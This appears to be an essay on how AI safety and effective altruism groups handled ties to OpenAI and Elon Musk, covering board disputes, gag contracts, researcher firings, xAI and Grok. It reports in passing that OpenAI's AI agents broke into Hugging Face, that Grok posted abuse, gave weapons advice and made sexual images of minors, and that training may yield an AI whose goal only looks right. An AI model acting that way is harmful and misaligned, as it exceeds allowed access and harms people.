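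Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a small addition. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI gave up a board seat for so little, it must have wanted something other than money, most obviously the public backing of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, gave a less suspicious account, recalling that Altman had been relaxed about the arrangement and saying that young organisations commonly give seats to their major funders. Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI could have benefited from the endorsement without bargaining for it.

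The same commenter, who had reread some of the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. They thought it would more likely have needed new investors and its for-profit company, set up in 2019, somewhat sooner. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance of a winner each time. On those invented numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and about a 26% chance of at least one winner, though the same sum matters much less to a lab that already has plenty of money. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI lab, thought the analogy was bad because investors there had paid for a good story and modest milestones.

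The defence was vaguer about the influence that the grant was supposed to buy. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns", and it is hard to show what any one director changes. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones. He had left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was founding Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff.

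The movement also sent people to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours listed OpenAI jobs on a board it described as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some of the jobs, such as IT support and general software engineering, had little to do with safety. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours defended this in February 2024, writing that for some readers the best career step could be to work in AI labs "even in non-safety roles".

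### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Three were co-founders of the company, including Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. In their announcement they said that they no longer had confidence in him and that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example.

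Over the weekend, staff and investors asked the board to explain why it had removed Altman, and did not get an explanation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had not arisen from malfeasance or from the company's financial, safety or security practices, and described it as a breakdown in communication. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it and wrote that he regretted his part. By the following Wednesday Altman was back as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

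Other people guessed at the missing explanation. Some suspected a secret and dangerous breakthrough, and others a quarrel over how fast to sell products. Blaming effective altruism did the most harm to AI safety organisations. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The employees' letter alleged that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", which sounded like ideology to many readers. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors had misapplied their religion of effective altruism. Even Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance based on effective altruism was.

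Altman's removal came at a bad time, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. *Is effective altruism really to blame for the OpenAI debacle*, a forum post promoting an article on the subject, advertised a comparison between the two men's stories. The theory that effective altruism was to blame accounted for only half of the board's votes, since neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for two days before Altman's return, also said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors could have weakened the theory by describing what Altman had done.

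### What the directors alleged later

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary but not the report. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown of trust, not by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. Altman rejoined the board and said he should have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight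 should be unacceptable.

Toner gave examples two months later on The TED AI Show, a podcast. She alleged that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also alleged that he had lied to other directors to try to remove her, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She said two executives had described "psychological abuse" and shown the board screenshots.

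Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection but declined to go through it line by line. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter and pointed to WilmerHale's findings. OpenAI had already said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and had been arranged that way for speed.

Sutskever's evidence became public in late 2025 through a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Before the dismissal, he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever conceded that he had believed some of her accounts without checking them with the other people involved.

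The board therefore had plenty of examples when it dismissed Altman. Publishing all 52 pages would have been reckless, given what Sutskever later admitted, and naming the executives who had complained could have cost them their jobs. But the directors knew how they had heard about ChatGPT and whether Altman had told them about the fund. They could have published those two facts and conceded that other complaints were still unverified. Many readers might have found the facts too small to justify sacking a chief executive, and the employees might have revolted anyway, but the argument would at least have been about Altman's conduct. Toner told her side six months later, after Altman had returned to his job and a law firm had reported.

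WilmerHale's findings contradict Toner less than Taylor's answer implied. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because he misled it, and the review's summary does not address her allegations one by one. The clearest conflict is between her allegation that Altman gave false information about safety processes and the summary's statement that product safety did not drive the decision. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators rejected her account or treated it as a complaint about candour.

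### Contracts that forbade criticism

Unlike former directors, many former OpenAI employees could not speak freely about the company until May 2024. That month Sutskever resigned along with Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety team with him, and reporters noticed how little former employees would say. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox that explained their silence. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

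OpenAI employees earned much of their income as equity, a share in the company's future value that they owned fully once they had worked there long enough. The exit documents implied that anyone who refused to sign the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, and said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* quotes him as saying he resigned because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle highly advanced AI responsibly.

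Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that bore his signature and contained similar powers. The signature does not prove that he knew, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely. OpenAI promised to leave people's equity alone whether or not they signed, and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

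The agreements also harmed AI safety organisations, many of which had hired former OpenAI staff or relied on their opinion of the company. Someone secretly barred from criticising OpenAI looks the same as someone with no complaints, so colleagues could infer nothing from former staff's years of polite silence. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a 2024 LessWrong post, made this point about the safety researchers who left in OpenAI's early years, and added that the agreements made it hard to trust any promise from the company again.

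After OpenAI lifted its ban on disparagement, people could give their opinions of the company, but confidentiality clauses still restricted the facts they could disclose. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter whose text appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. It asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk and to let staff raise concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted how few specifics the signatories offered. The board's announcement had also lacked specifics, but the signatories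 had a different reason, since they risked a lawsuit if they described what they had seen.

Restrictions on current staff also led to departures. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left that October and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

### The argument over denouncing OpenAI

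The job board post accepted that AI safety organisations might need working relations with OpenAI, and that a few strong-minded people might do good there, but it objected to giving the company free recruitment and good standing. Two groups of safety researchers had now left, and several in the second group said they no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. The post argued that OpenAI should therefore have to show that a safety researcher could achieve something there. It added that an apology from Altman would not count for much, though his departure would.

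The head of the job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence in its commitment to preventing catastrophe. He had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement, and he still expected those jobs to do good. Several readers replied that job seekers would see a listing as an endorsement whatever he intended. One, who organised local AI safety groups, considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours until it put warnings on the listings. Another asked whether it would advertise an environmental manager's job at BP, where the clean-up work might be admirable but would also help BP sell oil.

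The case for having safety staff inside the companies is reasonable. Unlike outsiders, they learn what the companies are building, can leave a written record of warnings, and are already in place if the company's politics change. An engineer who eats lunch every day with someone worried about catastrophe may also take the worry more seriously than one who never meets such a person. The case is weaker if managers turn safety work into product work, as one commenter had heard was happening at OpenAI, or if employees who see something alarming stay quiet. It is stronger for technical research, where a company may want the same results as its critics, than for policy, where proposals that restrict the company may never be shared outside it.

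A later forum post, *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, called for effective altruists to break publicly with OpenAI. It cited the grant, Karnofsky's board seat, the two directors with ties to effective altruism and the years of job recommendations, and argued that staying silent after so much help made effective altruists look hypocritical. It also argued that OpenAI no longer deserved to count as an AI safety organisation. When readers asked what a denunciation would involve, the author suggested a petition, newspaper articles, and statements from MacAskill, Karnofsky, other leaders, 80,000 Hours and CEA that they did not endorse OpenAI.

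Many readers objected to the premise, saying that no body speaks for effective altruism and that plenty of its members had already denounced OpenAI. One did so in reply, calling the company's founding a strong candidate for the worst event in history. Another thought members might be slower to criticise Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works and in which Moskovitz has invested. A third liked the idea of making Altman a "villain" and thought a stand by whole organisations would reassure people who had doubted the movement since FTX.

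The lack of a central voice is a good reason for nobody to speak on behalf of the movement, but it does not excuse organisations that had ties to OpenAI from explaining them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, can say what it hoped to get from the $30 million it gave OpenAI and what it thinks it got. 80,000 Hours can say how many people it sent to OpenAI and whether it regrets any of the advice. Declaring only that OpenAI has nothing to do with the cause would be misleading about the years from 2017 to 2021, when Open Philanthropy's leader sat on OpenAI's board.

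A more practical drawback of turning Altman into a villain is that such a portrayal is harder to defend against OpenAI's lawyers than accurate, documented criticism. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* calls the company's work harmful and urges people to campaign against it, but advises them to name the harmful activities and avoid smears, partly because OpenAI can outspend them. OpenAI showed that it was willing to use its lawyers in 2025, when it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it.

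### The dismissals of October 2026

Events that began in July 2026 tested the case for working inside OpenAI. That month, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

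OpenAI first accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking its trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a four-page letter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking to the press or doing anything improper with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use the affair to restrict outside auditors. Each had heard a different reason for the dismissal.

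| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it |

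In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what AI models do.

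Press reports on 22 October gave more detail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with the outside AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three of leaking model designs, which they deny.

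Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can do his assigned job and still break a rule about which app to use. Disappearing messages look bad in an investigation, but people who discuss security problems also have good reasons to use them. Only the messages or OpenAI's full findings could show whether confidential designs left the company, which is the central question. Like the directors who removed Altman in 2023, OpenAI announced a loss of trust without disclosing the conduct behind it. An employer has some excuse, since it may face a lawsuit and owes former staff some privacy, but the three had invited OpenAI to send them its concerns in writing.

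OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He had been on the FTX Future Fund's team before working on safety at OpenAI. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the real reasons for his firing included a memo he wrote about weak security. He had also refused to sign the employees' letter against the board. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but warned that it was only one side. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

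The law offers little protection to insiders who take their worries to a nonprofit. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report problems inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to private outsiders or the press, and Bullock thought it probably should not. He declined to judge the dismissals until he knew what the researchers had shared. Congressman Greg Casar, however, called the dismissals "outrageous" and asked what OpenAI was hiding. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

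METR declined to comment. It had an interest in keeping quiet, because it needs OpenAI's permission to examine the company's systems, and OpenAI was then finalising contracts with outside assessors. But METR had already published weaknesses it found in OpenAI's monitoring, and it may have had no way of knowing what Korbak and the others had sent to anyone else. Unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it, METR could have confirmed whether its own exchanges with Korbak had followed the terms OpenAI set for the investigation. That was the only part of the dispute it knew first-hand, and it could have addressed it without taking a side on the dismissals.

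## Elon Musk as donor, ally and rival developer

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, for a worldwide programme of AI safety research grants. Leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and Musk gave their concern as his reason. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying "I agree with them." He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Over the next decade he founded a competing AI company, helped dismantle America's foreign aid agency, and continued to warn that AI was dangerous.

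### A donor worth advertising

In 2015 the organisations that benefited from Musk's gift were keen to mention him. A week after the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed eight outlets that had covered it, including Wired and the Christian Science Monitor. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) began its headline by identifying Musk as one of its advisers.

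FLI planned to give away about $6 million of Musk's donation in its first round, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million so FLI could fund more applicants. One grant of £1 million went jointly to CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credits both funders in the text but only Musk in the headline. Few people had heard of the field at the time, and Musk's fame got it covered in newspapers that would have ignored a foundation's grant.

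Musk also spoke about AI that summer at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, where he met William MacAskill. In 2022 he recommended MacAskill's book on the long-term future to his Twitter followers as "a close match for my philosophy", though he never said he belonged to the movement.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most respected researchers, but Reuters put Musk in its headline. It also reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's main funder, citing the European Union's register of lobbyists. Two days later Reuters ran a second story, "AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research", in which researchers whose work the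 letter cited complained that it dwelt on imagined catastrophes and neglected present harms. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was not aimed at any one company.

Musk was by then a smaller donor than the coverage implied. The cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin had made an enormous gift in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* now describes him as "our largest donor by far". Reporters had a register entry and Musk's famous name to work from, and FLI had done little to publicise the size of Buterin's gift. Fuller disclosure before the letter came out would have corrected the record, though Musk would probably still have made headlines as a signatory.

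The suspicion that Musk wanted to slow his competitors was harder to dismiss, because he had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada earlier that month. He launched it as xAI in July. Fortune (2023) reported the launch alongside his call for a pause and his 2017 claim that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". Bengio and Russell had no such company, but they had signed the same letter, and opponents of its proposal could now describe it as a businessman's trick. Nobody can say how the letter would have fared without Musk, but it would probably have reached fewer people and given them one less reason to distrust it.

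### A dollar a year

When xAI opened its website, the only adviser it listed was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Two months earlier, CAIS had published its one-sentence warning about extinction and had warned in its newsletter that a new AI company under Musk would increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety.

Hendrycks told TIME, in its article *Dan Hendrycks*, how he came to join the company he had warned about. He emailed Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's senior staff, to ask what it planned to do about safety, and the conversation led to his recruitment. He did not meet Musk until late in the process. He continued to run CAIS and, to avoid a conflict of interest, took a salary of $1 a year and no shares.

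He stood by the newsletter's warning, calling competitive pressure "the largest risk factor". He said that he raised it at his first meeting with Musk, and that Musk agreed they "should not try to win the extinction race". He looked to governments and international bodies to restrain the race. He expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading company whether or not he helped, and he preferred to be there advising it on safety. 80,000 Hours made the same argument for safety jobs at OpenAI. The argument is stronger for an unpaid adviser because he can resign without losing his income, though an adviser who spends most of his time elsewhere also sees less than an employee does, which weakens it.

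When the news came out, other AI safety researchers raised a different objection, asking him whether he could have advised xAI privately or sent someone less prominent. CAIS had chosen a name that made it sound like the centre of the field, and it had organised the field's best-known statement. Policymakers already suspected that warnings about extinction helped AI companies by distracting people from immediate harms and inviting rules that suited large developers. That suspicion would be more reasonable if a public representative of AI safety held a post at one of those companies, even if the post never affected his judgement. If xAI turned out to want only a reputation for caution, to help it win staff, customers or political influence, the head of CAIS would be the most useful name it could have.

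xAI offered few other signs of caution. Only one member of its founding team, Tony Wu, appeared on the list of people who had signed the CAIS statement, according to *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety?*, although some signatories of that statement do not appear on the public list. Musk's own safety plan was to build an AI that was as curious as possible, which he thought would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* objected that engineers have no way to write a goal like curiosity into an AI. They reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour during training, and many different inner goals could produce the behaviour they reward. xAI might therefore aim for curiosity and get something that only looked like it during training.

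The appointment also linked Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the safety nonprofit CAIS, to Musk's company without their agreement. VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI* reported that more than 90% of CAIS's funding came through Open Philanthropy, and described the effective altruism movement as controversial.

Hendrycks disclosed his tie to xAI and its terms fully and early. CAIS included the Verge's report of the appointment, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (Peters and Roth, 2023), in its own newsroom. When he took part in a Singapore government event in April 2025, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) introduced him as xAI's safety adviser and mentioned his $1 salary.

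Hendrycks's small salary countered only the accusation that he was motivated by money. In 2024 he helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Critics pointed out that he had invested in Gray Swan AI, a company that made tools for auditing AI models, and that the bill would require companies to use such tools. He said he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Musk supported the bill that August, when most of the industry opposed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Musk's support is the best evidence that friendly relations with him had some value for AI safety policy, although he had favoured AI regulation for years before he met Hendrycks.

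Two months after the veto, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models. He joked that the job paid twelve times as much as the one at xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, saw that his value to Scale lay in his closeness to Musk. Musk had supported Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election eight days before, so the appointment might help Scale with the new administration. Hendrycks could sell shares in Gray Swan, but he would have had to resign to give up his access to Musk. Anyone who disliked the statement that CAIS organised in November 2026 against Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, could cast doubt on it by pointing to the same tie.

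### Musk in government and Grok on X

In January 2025 Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body created to cut federal spending. One of its first targets was USAID, which ran most American foreign aid and had closed by the summer. Effective altruists had spent fifteen years persuading people to pay for cheap medicines in poor countries, and USAID had been one of the largest buyers. Musk, an old donor with eccentric opinions, was now undoing work that the movement existed to support.

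Then in July xAI's chatbot, Grok, began posting antisemitic abuse on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to the code around the model, which had caused Grok to echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours. In the same week the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model for dangerous abilities.

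Researchers at competing companies were the most prominent critics. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and methods of suicide, and that nobody could tell whether the company had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless", and Fortune (2025) also reports his observation that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Barak said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition", and Marks admitted that OpenAI and Google had problems of their own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* (Al-Sibai) cites an anonymous researcher on LessWrong who had tried the model and reported "no meaningful safety guardrails".

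Hendrycks replied that it was "false" to say xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But the results were not public, and xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI and now works independently, told TechCrunch that governments and the public "deserve to know" how companies handle such risks. As an insider, Hendrycks could correct outsiders' factual error but could not show them the evidence, and his post at xAI gave them a reason to discount his word. A CAIS director with no ties to xAI could have joined Adler in asking for the results. xAI did publish a system card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release, but outsiders cannot know whether Hendrycks, the public criticism or an existing plan was responsible.

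FLI had taken more money from Musk than CAIS ever did, but it was freer to criticise him. By that July it was funded by Buterin's endowment and did not need more money from Musk. That month it published a safety index in which outside experts graded seven AI companies. xAI received a D, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, rejected OpenAI's apparent belief that Musk was directing its critics, and said much of the AI safety community was quite critical of xAI too.

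### A warning to investors

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and prepared to sell shares to the public. Half of xAI's founders had left by then. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, who had led xAI's research and safety work, was among those who resigned that month.

Before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to potential investors. They argued that the market might be overlooking xAI's risks and that investors "need more information to reasonably price" SpaceX's exposure to AI, according to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*. This approach was unusual for the field. Investors can care about fines without caring about extinction, and a complaint about missing information is easier to defend than a prediction of disaster. The letter also counts against the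 idea that OpenAI's critics work for Musk, since some of OpenAI's former staff were now criticising his company.

SpaceX conceded part of the argument in its own warnings to investors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* describes official investigations that began after people used Grok to make degrading images of women and sometimes of minors. But the letter did not visibly harm the share sale. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, the top of its reported target range. Four days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the US securities regulator that the filing had left out the departures of xAI's founders. Most buyers were presumably investing in rockets and satellites, so the sale is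 a poor test of whether investors believed the warnings about AI.

In October, a former xAI engineer told a New York City Council hearing that Grok posed serious safety risks and that the company had wrongfully dismissed him (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). At the start of December, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

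Musk still spoke up for AI safety. In September 2026 he said on a podcast that the danger was "very significant at this point", and that people should believe the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI who described their own models as dangerous. Legum (2026) opened *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* with this remark, and went on to doubt whether AI executives meant what they said. AI safety organisations can decline Musk's money and advice, but they cannot prevent him from agreeing with them in public.

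### Should the movement disown him?

In early 2025, while USAID was being taken apart, effective altruists argued on their forum over whether the movement should publicly disavow Musk.

One effective altruist argued that the movement's leaders should publicly disown Musk. Outsiders could see that he had spoken at its conference, paid for research its members cared about and praised a book by its best-known philosopher, and he was now acting against its principles. If the leaders kept quiet, people would assume that they approved or did not mind, and the movement's good ideas would suffer by association. The response to FTX had shown the harm that delay could do. Anyone who searched for Musk and effective altruism should find its leaders saying that he was not an altruist, and any organisation that still took his money should publicly return it. The proposer denied that this was a partisan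 demand, saying that the movement should also condemn a left-wing president who scrapped USAID as a tool of American imperialism.

Some readers thought Musk hardly had a tie to break. They said he had endorsed one book and made some general remarks about AI, and had since mostly acted against what he had said. He had also given money to the Transgender Law Center in 2011, and nobody assumed that the center shared his current views. Another reader replied that speaking at EA Global and giving $10 million for AI safety amounted to more than a vague endorsement. A journalist could quickly use FLI's own website to disprove any claim that he never had anything to do with AI safety.

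Others objected, as in the argument over OpenAI, that nobody speaks for the whole movement, and that people who disagree about politics can still work together. The proposer pointed out that the movement's senior figures know how to make their views public when they want to. Musk never joined the movement, so nobody can expel him from it, but an organisation that took his money can still state its own views.

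The political objection was that condemning Musk could alienate people with power over AI. By 2025 many of the most powerful worked in the Trump administration or in Silicon Valley, and both groups were tired of seeing people denounced for their opinions. They would see a ritual condemnation as unserious and might stop listening to AI safety groups. A lawyer in the discussion replied that people can dislike seeing a man punished for his beliefs and still accept criticism of what a powerful official does in office. Another participant doubted that many people who liked both the aid cuts and the cuts to government work on AI safety had ever been open to persuasion. The objection is a good reason not to call Musk a bad person, but a much weaker reason not to state how many patients a particular cut will leave without HIV drugs. Some conservatives also opposed cutting off those drugs.

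The longest exchange was about fairness. The main advocate of fairness argued that a movement built on reason and evidence should not disown anybody without something like a trial. Disowning Musk might also affect others, such as his supporters inside the movement, who could lose their jobs or grants or have to keep quiet. The proposal called for the movement to pick a side, and it criticised the moderators of an unofficial discussion board for failing to condemn members who had defended a writer accused of racism.

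The lawyer answered that due process restrains bodies with power over people, such as a government or a university disciplining a student, and has never restrained citizens who criticise a senior official. Musk would be owed very little process even under the test American courts use, which weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of extra safeguards. He would lose almost nothing if effective altruists criticised him, and he could reply on the social network he owned. Nobody disputed that his public statements were his, and a small movement could hardly hold a hearing on each new one.

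The advocate of due process conceded that he did not expect the standards of a federal court and would accept something like the informal inquiries that the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team already carries out. But he pointed out that people can misjudge what a statement means even when they are sure who made it. He also thought the number of Musk's offences was a reason to pick one or two clear ones and prove them properly, as a prosecutor would. He has the stronger argument on the narrow question. An organisation can say that closing USAID was wrong without following a procedure, but it needs one if it wants to dismiss an employee, bar someone from a conference or withdraw a grant because of whom that person supports. The original proposal had not made clear how far it would go.

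Some people on both sides favoured a middle position, criticising Musk's actions but not his character. They argued that people find it easier to change what they do than to accept that they are bad. They wanted detailed explanations of one or two of Musk's decisions, written so that his admirers would recognise their own views and might read to the end. Such a piece takes days to write, while a denunciation takes minutes, but it can change the mind of someone who likes Musk and gives hostile readers less to misrepresent.

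One reader objected to the demand to return Musk's money, arguing that a charity that distributes medicine would hand out fewer pills if it refused his donations. This would please people who shared the charity's politics but fail the patients it was set up to help. The proposer withdrew the demand, explaining that it had been written in anger, and suggested instead that organisations should take Musk's money if it will do good, but must not let it buy their cooperation or silence. The more they take, the more they would need to say about what he does wrong. This rule is attractive, but it would be hardest to follow for the groups that rely most on him.

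In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names Musk as the source of its first grant programme and says that it will not accept donations from companies trying to build AI that matches humans across the board, including Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI". It also says that it is not affiliated with effective altruism and that donors have no say in its decisions, apart from Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. This description is close to honest and denounces no one. The policy rules out gifts from companies but does not mention gifts from their owners. If Musk or an Anthropic founder offered a personal donation, FLI would have to decide what the policy is meant to achieve.

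### What his name costs

Everyone in that argument was guessing how much an association with Musk would hurt. One participant cited YouGov figures in which Americans liked Musk better than Joe Biden or Bill Gates, and another replied that his ratings were falling, depended heavily on party and were very low in Europe. Such polls measure what people think of Musk, not what they think of someone who once took his money.

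Car sales are a closer measure of cost. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen, Levinsohn and colleagues (2025) compared monthly new-car registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. They estimated that between October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, and April 2025, Tesla would have sold 67–83% more cars in the United States, or 1 million to 1.26 million more, if he had stayed out of partisan politics. Other manufacturers sold 17–22% more electric and hybrid cars as a result, so many of the lost customers still bought an electric or hybrid car, but from another company.

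A nonprofit should expect a much smaller effect. Musk runs Tesla and owns a large part of it, so a customer who buys one of its cars is paying him, and other people can see the car. Someone who reads an FLI report gives him nothing. Tesla's losses also followed from what Musk was doing at the time, while his gift to FLI was ten years old. Most people have never heard of FLI or CAIS, let alone who funded them.

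Donors and young researchers whom AI safety groups want to attract can switch to a close substitute, as Tesla's customers did, because several organisations do similar work and most of them have no tie to Musk. These donors and researchers are also far more likely than the average voter to know about the tie. An organisation could lose some of its best applicants without any change in its public reputation, much as effective altruism lost newsletter subscribers and donors after FTX while most Americans noticed nothing.

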